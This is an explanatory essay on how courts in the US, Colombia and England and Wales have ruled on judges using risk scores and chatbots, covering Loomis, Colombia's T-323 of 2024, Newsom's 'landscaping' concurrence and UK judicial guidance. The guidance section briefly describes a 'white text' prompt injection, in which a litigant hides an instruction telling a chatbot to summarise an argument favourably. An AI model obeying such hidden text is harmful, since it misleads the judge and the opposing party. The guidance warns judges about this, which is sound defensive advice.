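# What judges and courts have said about AI tools and who decides a case

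## State v. Loomis: risk scores in sentencing

A judge has to decide a case personally and give reasons, so that a higher court can review the decision. Judges usually have help from law clerks and interns, who research the law and often write first drafts, but the judge who signs the decision is responsible for it. Software now does some of this work. Courts in several countries have said that artificial intelligence (AI) may assist a judge but may not decide a case. Colombia's Constitutional Court, for example, forbids using AI to replace the judge.

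The cases involve risk scores and generative AI. A risk score is a number or band that predicts a person's behaviour from the record of people with similar traits. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Perplexity, that writes text in answer to a request. It can produce hallucinations, which are false material presented as fact, such as a case that does not exist. Risk scores do not produce fake cases, but they can be wrong about a person, who may have no way to show why. Both tools can encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Outsiders can look for this bias only if there is disclosure, which means the judge states, in the decision or to the parties, that they used AI and how.

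The best-known American ruling on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in July 2016. The defendant argued that the use of COMPAS, a commercial questionnaire-based tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the state takes away liberty or property. Writing for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) held that a sentencing judge may consider a COMPAS score if it is not the determinative factor, meaning the one that settles the outcome.

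### How the score entered the sentence

Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five counts over a drive-by shooting in which prosecutors believed he was the driver. Loomis denied any role in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less severe counts: attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The state dismissed the other three but had them "read in", which allowed the judge to weigh them at sentencing. The two offences he admitted carried a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

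The judge then ordered a presentence report, which gives background on the offender. The report included a COMPAS assessment, which uses the criminal file and an interview to produce a bar chart scoring pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. In the report, the Department of Corrections warned against using the scores to set the severity of a sentence or to choose between prison and release, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them.

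At sentencing, Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including his history on supervision, and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years of confinement and five years of supervision after release.

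Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about incarceration and that judges knew very little about how it worked. Judge Horne refused. He said he had used the scores to corroborate what he had already found, and that without them "the sentence would have been exactly the same".

### The three due process arguments

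Loomis first argued that the secrecy of COMPAS violated a defendant's right to a sentence based on accurate information. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors or computed the scores. Loomis cited *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence never saw. Bradley found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about his record (12 previous arrests, for example). He could correct the answers or argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong.

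That answer is incomplete because a defendant who can check every input still cannot tell whether the formula gives one of them too much weight.

 Thompson had testified that the judge did not even know whether COMPAS compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The court also reviewed the research on accuracy, which was mixed. A New York study had found the recidivism scale satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison department had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same department found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not completed a validation study of its own. The news organisation ProPublica, using data on 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, had concluded that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often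 than white ones. Northpointe disputed this. Bradley wrote that the court was in no position to judge the science, and the court responded to the doubts by requiring warnings.

Loomis's second argument was that a score built from group data cannot produce an individualized sentence. Thompson compared COMPAS to the way insurers sort drivers, and Northpointe's guide described the score as a prediction about groups. The Department of Corrections acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision would score medium or high for violence even if he had never committed a violent offence. Bradley accepted that a sentence would raise due process problems if the score were the determinative factor. But she reasoned that, as one factor among others, the score gives the judge more information and so helps to fit the sentence to the person. Without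 it, judges often had to rely on intuition, and the court had warned in an earlier case against conclusions about human nature that "seem to be intuitively correct at the moment". The department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and Bradley expected judges to exercise the same discretion.

The third argument concerned gender. Because COMPAS's method was secret, the parties could not agree on how it used gender. Loomis contended that it treated gender as a cause of crime, and the state replied that it merely compared each offender with others of the same gender. Bradley held that, since men reoffend more often than women, a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both sexes, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender. Loomis had brought no equal protection claim, so the court did not decide whether an accurate generalisation about men is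 a lawful basis for treating an individual man more harshly.

### What judges may and may not do with a score

Under the ruling, a judge may use a COMPAS score as one relevant factor in:

- diverting low-risk offenders who would otherwise go to prison;
- assessing whether an offender can live safely and effectively under supervision in the community;
- setting the terms of probation and supervision, and the response to violations.

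A judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge may consider the score when assessing whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community, but it may not be the deciding factor. The judge must also explain the other factors that independently support the sentence.

These rules are hard to separate in practice. A judge who finds that an offender cannot safely remain in the community will usually send that offender to prison, and Horne had cited the scores when he ruled out probation. Bradley avoided the difficulty by finding that he had given the scores "little or no weight".

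The court added a written notice. Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list the limits above and caution the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked its trade secret to withhold how it weighs factors and determines scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk;
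- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a cross-validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change;
- the Department of Corrections was the intended user, for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and the developer did not design COMPAS for sentencing.

Horne had seen the department's limits but none of these five cautions. The court still upheld the sentence because he had said he would have imposed the same one without the scores.

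Two justices agreed with the result and wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Drake Roggensack worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" as if they meant the same thing. She cited dictionary definitions to show that considering a score means observing it and weighing it with other things, while relying on it means depending on it. In her view, a court may consider COMPAS, but relying on it for the sentence would violate due process. The distinction is clear enough as an instruction to a judge, but much less useful to an appeal court, which has a transcript of what the judge said and cannot see how much the judge depended on the score.

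Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required every judge who considers a risk tool to evaluate, on the record, its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the individual sentence. She also criticized the court for turning down Northpointe's request to file a brief. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," as the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

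### Can a judge know what settled the sentence?

The determinative-factor test depends on how the judge reasoned, and in *Loomis* the evidence of that came mostly from the judge himself. Horne gave his assurance that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS only after the challenge, in a ruling that defended the sentence. There is no reason to think he was insincere, but nobody can observe what he would have done at a hearing without the three risk scores. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have contested the same sentence had it contained no reference to COMPAS. That concession establishes that the other reasons were legally sufficient for the sentence, but not that Horne would have imposed it for those reasons alone, since the same facts could have supported a shorter one.

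Using risk scores to corroborate a decision makes the problem worse, because a judge who is leaning towards prison may stop hesitating after seeing three high scores, and could later say truthfully that the scores had only confirmed the decision.

The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), doubted that written warnings would help. Judges read in the notice that studies have "raised questions", but not which studies or how serious the questions are, so they cannot tell how far to discount a score. Most judges could not evaluate the tool themselves, because its method is a trade secret. They also face pressure to rely on the scores, since official bodies endorse the tools, people find it hard to defy an algorithm's recommendation, and a number, once seen, pulls later judgments towards it even when it is weak evidence, an effect known as anchoring. The comment proposed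 excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting their use until more research was available.

A survey of Virginia judges gives some support to the concern that judges may not understand the risk tools they use. According to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), only 29% said they were "very familiar" with their tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or slightly familiar with it.

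The best reply is that judges without a score still predict reoffending by instinct, which nobody can audit either. The duty to give independent reasons at least leaves something for an appeal court to examine. It is also not obvious that judges defer to the scores. In Pennsylvania, which introduced a sentencing risk tool in 2020, judges "overwhelmingly ignore" its recommendations, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). In Virginia, Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that judges' use of scores varied widely and that their attitudes were divided. If judges disregard the tools this freely, the danger that they will quietly let a score decide the sentence looks smaller than the Harvard comment suggested.

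### What happened in Virginia

Sentencing records can show how judges use risk scores without relying on the judges' own accounts. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a points checklist built by Virginia's sentencing commission, which was quite different from COMPAS. From July 2002 the state applied it to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent record and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. Points depended on age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal history. The commission chose a cutoff meant to pick out the 25% at lowest risk. For anyone below it, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, which meant no incarceration or, for some of those facing prison, a shorter stay in jail. Judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

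The method, regression discontinuity, compares people just on either side of the cutoff. The researchers found no sudden change there in age, race, prior convictions or recommended sentence. The box did change at the cutoff, so a jump in sentences at the same point is good evidence of the box's effect. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases that carried one.

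Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible with ineligible defendants before and after the tool was introduced. Incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall overall, because judges treated low scorers more leniently but high scorers more harshly. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Part of the explanation is that judges continued to sentence young defendants leniently. Being under 30 added 13 points to a risk score, more than the nine added for five or more previous adult incarcerations, but many judges see youth as a reason for leniency. The journal version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac 2024), reached the same broad conclusion, that judges responded to the tool but departed from it in systematic ways, with no detectable gain in public safety.

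The tool was not a strong predictor. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) calculated in the *Online Appendix* to the journal version that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their own more elaborate model reached only 59%.

The 44% figure suggests that judges don't simply obey the tool. But the jump at the cutoff is a problem for the *Loomis* test. Among defendants close to the line, about six in every hundred, on net, went to jail or stayed out because of a tick in a box. The tick was determinative for those six in the ordinary sense, yet nobody could identify them from the files, because each judge could have cited the offence and criminal record as independent reasons.

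These results may not apply to Wisconsin. Virginia's box made an explicit recommendation, while COMPAS prints bars that the judge must interpret. Guilty pleas account for nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia, so the results reflect how prosecutors used the scores as well as how judges did. The main data also come from the early 2000s, long before the Wisconsin notice existed, so they cannot show whether its five cautions would have reduced the jump.

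### After the ruling

Loomis took his case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which asked for the federal government's views in March 2017 and declined to hear the case that June, as the government had advised. Such a refusal sets no precedent and does not endorse the lower court's ruling. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017), the government accepted in its brief that risk scores raise "novel constitutional questions" but called this a poor case in which to answer them, partly because the Wisconsin courts had found that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Horne's remark therefore supported the government's argument against review.

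Iowa's Supreme Court heard a similar challenge in December 2018 but did not decide it. Montez Guise had pleaded guilty to burglary, and prosecutors recommended a suspended sentence with probation. His presentence report mentioned the state's risk tool, the Iowa Risk Revised, in one sentence, which recommended intensive supervision. The trial judge sentenced him to up to ten years in prison. On appeal Guise cited *Loomis* to argue that due process required clear information about the tool's limits. Justice Wiggins (2018), in *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise*, held that Guise had raised the point too late because his lawyer had not objected at sentencing, and that the record contained too little information to consider it on another basis. Guise could still bring a separate claim about his lawyer's performance.

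Justice Brent Appel agreed with the outcome but called the *Loomis* argument "certainly not frivolous". He recalled that for years the FBI gave testimony matching bullets to particular boxes, and juries heard it without the statistics that would have shown how little a match meant. Under Iowa law, he wrote, a tool's bare conclusions may not be "paraded around our courtrooms" unless the court also has the statistics needed to interpret them. The following year, in *State v. Headley*, the same court said that risk assessments "provide pertinent information that a sentencing judge may consider". Stevenson and Doleac record this in a survey that lists 27 states using some form of risk assessment at sentencing. Guise's lawyer had only one sentence to object to, yet a defendant's protection in Iowa depends heavily on a lawyer who objects in time.

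## Judges who consulted chatbots: Colombia and the United States

### A ruling in Cartagena

On 30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Judge Juan Manuel Padilla decided an appeal in Cartagena, Colombia, about an autistic boy's medical fees. He copied four of ChatGPT's answers into his judgment. The boy's mother, a single parent without steady work, had asked their health insurer to waive the charges for his therapy and to pay for transport to it. She then filed a tutela, a fast procedure that lets anyone in Colombia ask a judge to protect a fundamental right. A municipal judge ruled largely in her favour, and the insurer appealed.

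Padilla upheld that ruling, and most of his judgment followed the usual pattern. He listed the relevant articles of the constitution and cited a 2016 decision in which the Constitutional Court had ordered an insurer to provide transport and waive fees for another autistic child. Since the insurer had not disproved the mother's claim that she could not pay, he concluded that the fees were keeping the boy from care. He then announced that he would use AI to "extend the arguments of the decision adopted", and gave as his authority a 2022 law on technology in court proceedings. He put four questions to the free version of ChatGPT:

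- Is an autistic child exempt from fees for therapy? The answer was yes, under Law 1753 of 2015.
- Should judges grant tutelas in these cases? They probably would if the fees were harming the child's right to health, though every case depended on its facts.
- Is the fee a barrier to health care? In some cases, yes, especially for families with little money.
- Had the Constitutional Court ruled favourably in similar cases? Yes, but the answer did not name one.

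Padilla wrote that he meant to save drafting time, not to replace the judge's decision, and that he would check the information first. At least one error remained, because the exemption comes from other rules and not from Law 1753, which is a national development plan.

Padilla defended himself on the radio, saying that a clerk could have given him the same text and that judges would save many hours of "transcribing things that are already on the Internet". The comparison with a clerk is his best argument, but a judge can ask a clerk where a rule came from and get an answer worth checking. The chatbot's four answers to Padilla contained one legal reference, which was wrong.

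Juan David Gutiérrez, a Colombian academic, argued in Verfassungsblog's *ChatGPT in Colombian Courts* (2023) that Padilla had been transparent but neither informed nor responsible, because he had treated ChatGPT as an oracle. Gutiérrez found no sign in the judgment that Padilla had done the promised checking. When Gutiérrez put the same four questions to ChatGPT, he got slightly different answers. When he asked for supporting decisions of the Constitutional Court, ChatGPT invented the facts of one and cited another that did not exist. He argued that a judge who checks such material properly loses most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

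Gutiérrez is less convincing when he calls the answers "determinant" because they filled two of the seven pages and dealt with the central legal questions. The space they took up is poor evidence of their influence, and the 2016 precedent and the insurer's lack of proof were enough to decide the appeal.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

The Constitutional Court at first passed over the case but took it up after two of its justices and the national ombudsman insisted. Justice Juan Carlos Cortés González wrote the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) for a panel of three. The panel asked whether a judge or ChatGPT had decided the appeal, and whether the reasons were real or the product of hallucinations and bias.

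The panel began with the right to a "natural judge", a part of due process that entitles people to a judge whose authority the law established in advance. Colombian law requires judges to be citizens and, with few exceptions, qualified lawyers, so the panel reasoned that the natural judge must be human. If an AI system makes a decision without a judge's own assessment, the decision is invalid, however simple the case.

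The panel's definition of replacement also covers using AI in place of human reasoning to interpret the facts, weigh the evidence, give the reasons or reach the decision, and a judge who does any of these violates the right. Judges may use AI for administration, finding case law, and correcting or summarising text, as long as the tool does not create content, interpret facts or solve the case, and a person reviews the output.

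The panel applied this to Padilla and found no breach of due process, because he had identified his position, the law and the precedent, and had resolved the case, before he turned to ChatGPT. His judgment was therefore fully valid. On the merits, the panel went further than Padilla and ordered the insurer to pay for transport to all of the boy's medical appointments, not only his therapy.

The result is hard to reconcile with the panel's own definition, under which giving reasons is one of the tasks a judge may not hand over. Padilla had expressly adopted the chatbot's answers as additional grounds for his ruling. The panel answered that his own reasoning was already complete, so the generated text was a supplement. This reasoning resembles the determinative-factor test in *Loomis* and has the same weakness, because a judge can turn almost any chatbot text into a supplement by putting enough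 conventional reasoning before it.

The panel still called Padilla's use of the tool improper. He had protected privacy by entering no personal data, but he had included inaccurate information and asked questions aimed at resolving the case. The panel held that a judge may ask a general-purpose chatbot descriptive questions, such as what autism spectrum disorder is or where to look for case law, but must verify the answers. It also held that a judge may not ask the chatbot how to decide a case, as Padilla did when he asked whether judges should grant these tutelas.

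His disclosure also fell short, even though he had printed every question and answer. According to the panel, a judge who uses AI must:

- tell the parties during the proceedings;
- explain how they learned to use the tool properly;
- describe how it works, including its limitations;
- set out any reasoning about its use clearly and completely;
- reveal the data used and the place of the output in the decision;
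- justify why the tool was necessary and suitable.

Part of the evidence came from a small experiment in March 2024, when three members of Cortés's staff put Padilla's questions to ChatGPT 3.5 from separate accounts. One used his exact wording, another first identified as a Colombian labour judge, and the third as a law student. ChatGPT had given Padilla a plain yes on the exemption. Now it responded to his exact wording with general remarks about how the rules vary between countries, while it told the "labour judge" that under Colombian law the exemption could depend on the type of disability and the family's finances. The panel concluded that answers change with time and context. The test confirmed that nobody could verify Padilla's answers simply by asking again, but it was too small to separate the effects of time and context from random variation between runs, and the staff accidentally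 left out one of the original questions.

The staff also asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision, and it answered no. The panel took this as a sign that the tool knows its limits, but the answer is weak evidence of that because the same kind of system had supplied the wrong law.

### The guidelines that followed

The panel set out twelve criteria for using AI in the courts, including transparency, verification, human control and the "non-substitution of human rationality". It gave the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the council that administers the judiciary, four months to issue guidelines. Until then, judges had to apply the criteria themselves, as the council (2024) explained in a plain-language summary. The summary listed four ways in which a judge would fail in their duties: delegating reasoning to AI, concealing its use, not verifying its output, and failing to protect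 private data.

The council adopted the guidelines in December 2024. They bind around 38,000 staff in 6,500 courts, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Colombia* (2026). Staff may use AI for scheduling, translation and other administrative work. They may use it to summarise the facts of a case or draft procedural orders only with extra safeguards, such as detailed review. They may not use it to assess evidence, make value judgements or resolve legal problems. The guidelines also ban the free versions of commercial chatbots for judicial work. Padilla's consultation would now break at least two of these rules.

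However, the guidelines have no penalties of their own, and judges have reported using ChatGPT and Copilot unofficially to draft and summarise. In April 2025, 20 judges were also testing Copilot in a trial programme, and one said she now issued 20 rulings a week. That pace raises the question of whether each output gets a detailed review.

### Did the decision come first?

Padilla's judgment survived because he had decided the case before he consulted the chatbot. The Corte Constitucional believed this because of his sworn testimony and because the ChatGPT passage in the judgment comes after his own analysis.

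The order in which a judgment presents its reasoning is weak evidence of the order in which the judge worked, because judges rearrange their drafts. A judge who consulted a chatbot first could still put its answers at the end of the judgment. Padilla testified after his ruling had made news around the world, much as the sentencing judge in *Loomis* gave his assurance only after a challenge. Padilla's account is plausible because the 2016 precedent matched so closely, but dated drafts and chat timestamps would have been better evidence, and the panel relied on neither.

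The 2024 guidelines help a little by requiring staff to record the tool, its provider, the date of use, the prompts and the outputs. A later court could compare the date of use with the drafts, but it would still know only when the judge typed the question, which may be well before or after the judge made up their mind.

Sometimes a case file does show the order of events. In 2025 Colombia's Supreme Court of Justice annulled criminal proceedings because a draft conviction had a signature on it before the parties made their closing arguments. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that the court also warned against templates and automated drafting tools that anticipate the outcome. Padilla's judgment survived because he had decided early, but an early decision can itself be the fault if the judge has not yet heard the parties.

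All of this depends on someone knowing that a judge used AI. The Corte Constitucional acknowledged that such use had come to light only when judges declared it, and that there could be other cases the parties never learned about. Padilla faced years of scrutiny because he was open about it, and a judge who had pasted in the same text without quotation marks might have escaped scrutiny altogether.

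### Newsom and the meaning of "landscaping"

In the United States, the best-known judicial experiments with chatbots have concerned the narrower question of what a word ordinarily means. American judges often read an undefined term in a contract or statute as ordinary people would understand it, and usually look it up in dictionaries. In May 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, suggested that chatbots might also help.

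The case was the Eleventh Circuit's *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). Snell, a landscaper, had installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's garden and was sued over it. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word, and his insurer refused to defend him. The trial judge consulted dictionaries and ruled for the insurer. The appeals court upheld the ruling for a different reason. Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy.

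Newsom joined that opinion in full and added a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the outcome. *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (Losey, 2024) reprinted the concurrence with admiring notes. Newsom wrote that he had spent hours on the word "landscaping" before the court found another way to decide the case. The dictionaries did not give him a single criterion. When he looked at photographs of the trampoline, he felt that this was not landscaping, but he could not explain why and distrusted the instinct.

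He had a law clerk ask ChatGPT, "on a lark", for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It defined the word as altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and gave examples including paths, fences and water features. This matched his own sense of the word, which made him wary of accepting it too easily. He then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and ChatGPT's answer was yes. Google's Bard gave broadly similar answers to both questions.

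The chatbots did not help decide the case, contrary to Losey's title. Their answers favoured Snell, who lost. Those answers also contradicted Newsom's reaction to the photographs, so they did more than confirm his instinct.

The two questions deserve different treatment because the first was only about the meaning of a word, which a judge might look up in a dictionary. Answering the second meant applying the word to the facts of the dispute, which is the judge's job. Newsom conceded that asking it "might have been a mistake", and under the Colombian distinction between describing and deciding, it would not have been allowed.

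Newsom's main argument for chatbots was that their makers train them on how people actually write. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data contained 400 to 500 billion words, from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. He also argued that the models can use context, for example to distinguish a baseball bat from the animal, and that they cost judges and litigants little or nothing. He said that using them could also be more transparent than current practice, since few readers know how editors choose and order dictionary definitions. He accepted that the training data miss speech that never reaches the internet, which could leave some groups underrepresented.

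He wanted courts to consider the answers only as possible "additional datapoints" and did not think his proposal would lead to robot judges, as a commentary published by the Australian Taxation Office notes.

### Thirty answers, and one about a dog

Newsom returned to the subject that September in *United States v. Deleon*. The court had to decide whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun, which would lengthen his sentence. Dictionaries define the two words separately but not the phrase, so Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question about its ordinary meaning, ten times each. The thirty answers differed in length and structure but shared the core idea that physical restraint involves tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. The court nevertheless upheld the longer sentence because its precedents required it, so the chatbots' answers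 again did not decide the case.

Newsom thought the small variations supported the method, since people asked the same question would also answer in slightly different ways. He wrote that it would be "myopic to ignore" the models, in a passage that Policyholder Pulse quotes. But ten answers from one model, unlike answers from ten people, show only how much that model varies when the question stays the same. The more serious worry is what happens when the question changes.

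Research from 2025 suggests that rewording a legal question can change a model's answer considerably. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, the law professor Jonathan Choi found that models' legal judgements were highly sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt and the choice of model, so a motivated judge could pick the combination that gave the preferred answer. *Not Ready for the Bench*, by Purushothama and colleagues, found that changing a question's format could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and that models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's judgements. Newer models have since replaced the ones studied and may be more consistent. A judge could test this by rewording the question, which Newsom did not do in his thirty runs.

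A reader also cannot trace an answer to its sources. Two Colombian civil-society groups, Fundación Karisma and El Veinte, told the Corte Constitucional that a model may favour North American or European case law because its training data contain more of it, and that users cannot detect this. The problem is less serious for a common English word than for Colombian health law, but it weakens Newsom's claim about transparency. He published his questions and the models' answers, which is more than most judges do with their dictionary searches, but nobody can inspect the usage behind those answers. The debate continued in August 2026, when Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* described the models as useful but "subject to error and bias".

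In *Ross v. United States*, decided by the District of Columbia Court of Appeals in February 2025, an appellate judge asked a chatbot about a fact rather than the meaning of a word. A trial judge had convicted a woman of animal cruelty for leaving her dog in a car on a very hot day. The majority reversed the conviction for lack of evidence. Judge Joshua Deahl, dissenting, thought it common knowledge that such heat harms a dog. He asked ChatGPT, and its answer supported his view. When he described the facts of an older case, about a dog left out in the cold, the answer was much less definite. Judge John Howard, who sided with the majority, wrote separately about the privacy, security, reliability and bias risks of AI. He did not object to Deahl's use of ChatGPT, because he did not think Deahl had delegated the decision to it.

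Howard was right about delegation, but Deahl's question raises a different problem. The prosecution has to prove that a dog suffers in a hot car, and the defence cannot cross-examine a chatbot that a judge consults after the trial. Litigants in a Colombian medical negligence case made a related request in March 2026, asking for ChatGPT Pro to analyse records and expert reports at a hearing. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that the court refused, partly because no identifiable expert would be accountable for the output. Deahl's use was far more limited, and he could fairly reply that judges appeal to common knowledge all the time without any source.

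Chief Justice John Roberts had discussed the broader question in his year-end report for 2023, five months before *Snell*. He predicted that human judges would be around "for a while" but that AI would significantly affect their work, particularly in trial courts. As an example of human judgment, he described a judge at sentencing assessing a defendant's sincerity, where much can depend on a shaking hand or a moment's hesitation. He gave a different reason for appeal judges: they often decide how the law should develop, while AI draws largely on existing information, which "can inform but not make such decisions". Both reasons depend on what machines can do, so better machines could weaken them, whereas Colombia's requirement of a human judge rests on its constitution and would apply even if a machine judged better.

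## England and Wales: official guidance and the debate over machine decisions

### A paragraph from ChatGPT

In September 2023 Lord Justice Colin Birss, a Court of Appeal judge, told a Law Society conference that he had used a paragraph written by ChatGPT in one of his judgments. He had asked it to summarise an area of law and found the result "jolly useful". He could tell that the text was acceptable because he already knew the answer and had been about to write much the same paragraph himself. He took full personal responsibility for it.

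Padilla had done something similar in Cartagena earlier that year, but Birss was better placed to catch a mistake. A judge who knows the area well will usually notice a wrong statute, and Padilla missed one. This kind of check works only for text the judge could have written unaided, so the tool saves little besides typing. Nobody else could repeat Birss's check, because he did not name the judgment.

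### Three versions of the guidance

In December 2023 the senior judges issued written advice, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2023). It covers all judges and tribunal members under the Lady Chief Justice and the Senior President of Tribunals, along with their clerks and support staff. The judges behind it called it a first step, according to Legal Futures' *Generative AI could be useful "secondary tool", judges told*. They have updated it twice, but the tasks they consider suitable for AI are still much the same:

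- summarising long texts, as long as the judge makes sure the summary is accurate;
- suggesting topics for presentations;
- administrative work, such as writing emails and memoranda.

The guidance advises judges against using chatbots for legal research, because they are a poor way to find new information that the judge cannot verify. A chatbot may still remind judges of material they would recognise as correct, which is roughly how Birss used it. The guidance also advises against using chatbots for legal analysis, because public ones "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". The judges kept that sentence word for word in both updates, although chatbots had improved greatly in the meantime. This reason weakens as models improve, while Colombia's outright ban does not.

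Judges are personally responsible for anything that goes out in their name. They must check AI output before relying on it, and should treat whatever they type into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". But they have no general duty to disclose that they used AI, just as they have none to disclose a clerk's help, because English judges do not usually have to describe the research behind a judgment. The parties therefore normally find out only if the judge tells them.

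In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended that the court should be told when AI helped to prepare a witness statement or expert report, as Legal Futures reported in *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Witnesses would then face a stricter rule than judges, who could keep their own use of AI private. The difference may be justified because a witness statement is evidence, while a judgment sets out its own reasons. However, the parties cannot tell from those reasons what the judge read in full and what the judge read in summary.

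The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) reissued the guidance under the same title on 14 April 2025. The main change was that judges now had Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their work devices, in a version that keeps what they enter private. The original guidance had told them to assume that any AI tool could make their entries public, and the update limited that warning to public tools. It also added transcribing and summarising meetings to the list of suitable tasks, and asked judges to remind people without lawyers that they are responsible for AI material they put before the court.

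The third version, again from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025), has a more cautious tone. Judges "must always read the underlying documents", and AI cannot replace their direct engagement with the evidence. They should check any research results against authoritative legal sources and remember that wrong answers "are not infrequent". Judges are also warned about "white text", text that a computer can read but a person cannot see. A litigant could use it to hide an instruction in a submission, telling a chatbot to summarise the argument favourably, and a judge who read only the summary would be unlikely to notice.

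This version has two dates. One official copy has 8 October 2025 on its cover, while the copy that the immigration-law service EIN reproduced in *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence* has 31 October. Doughty Street Chambers' *Updated Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* also dates the update to 31 October. The wording appears to be the same, so the judges most likely settled the text on 8 October and published it on 31 October. In the announcement, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), Birss again stressed that judges are personally responsible for "all material produced in their name".

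The October text no longer has a section on Copilot. However, the Nuffield Foundation, a research charity, found in its July 2026 review, *AI and justice*, that judges across the courts and tribunals still had access to the tool.

### *Evans v HMRC*

In August 2025, four months after the first update, a tax judge used AI for a decision. The First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) concerned eleven appeals over tax planning that used offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. The taxpayers wanted HMRC, the tax authority, to hand over more documents. Judge Christopher McNall ruled on the request without a hearing and explained his use of AI in eight paragraphs at the end of the decision.

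McNall had used AI "principally" to summarise the documents, and not for legal research. He described Copilot Chat and its privacy protections, which strongly implies that this was the tool he used. He thought the case suitable because it was a self-contained procedural matter and the parties had made all their arguments in writing. He had heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. He also cited a 2024 direction in which the Senior President of Tribunals told judges to make full use of tools that speed up decisions.

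The judge treated the summaries as a first draft and said he had satisfied himself that they were accurate. He wrote, "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material," and described the weighing of the arguments and the terms of the order as "entirely mine". He took his standard from the Upper Tribunal case *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC*, which requires that a fair reading of a decision make clear that the judge brought independent judgment to the issues.

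McNall disclosed more than the guidance required, since he had no duty to mention AI at all. But he published neither the summaries nor his prompts, and he did not explain how he checked the output. He also wrote, incorrectly, that the guidance "mandated" Copilot Chat. The April text only introduced the tool as available, and still contained advice on using public chatbots. This mistake is harmless and anyone can spot it because the guidance is public, but the parties could not check the summaries for mistakes because they never saw them.

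### Can a summary shape the decision?

The ruling contains good evidence that McNall did his own thinking, because his order would be hard to copy from a summary of the submissions. He accepted neither side's position in full. He ordered HMRC to search again for tax returns and forms, narrowed the taxpayers' request for correspondence, and refused them HMRC's internal papers and its exchanges with foreign tax authorities. He also departed from the tribunal's usual rule by making HMRC disclose documents that hurt its own case.

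A summary could still influence a judge earlier, by affecting which facts the judge notices. HMRC said it had reviewed nine boxes of papers and disclosed 417 documents. The taxpayers answered that they held eight documents from 2002 missing from HMRC's list, and letters that seemed to contradict its case. These details helped persuade McNall that the search had been inadequate.

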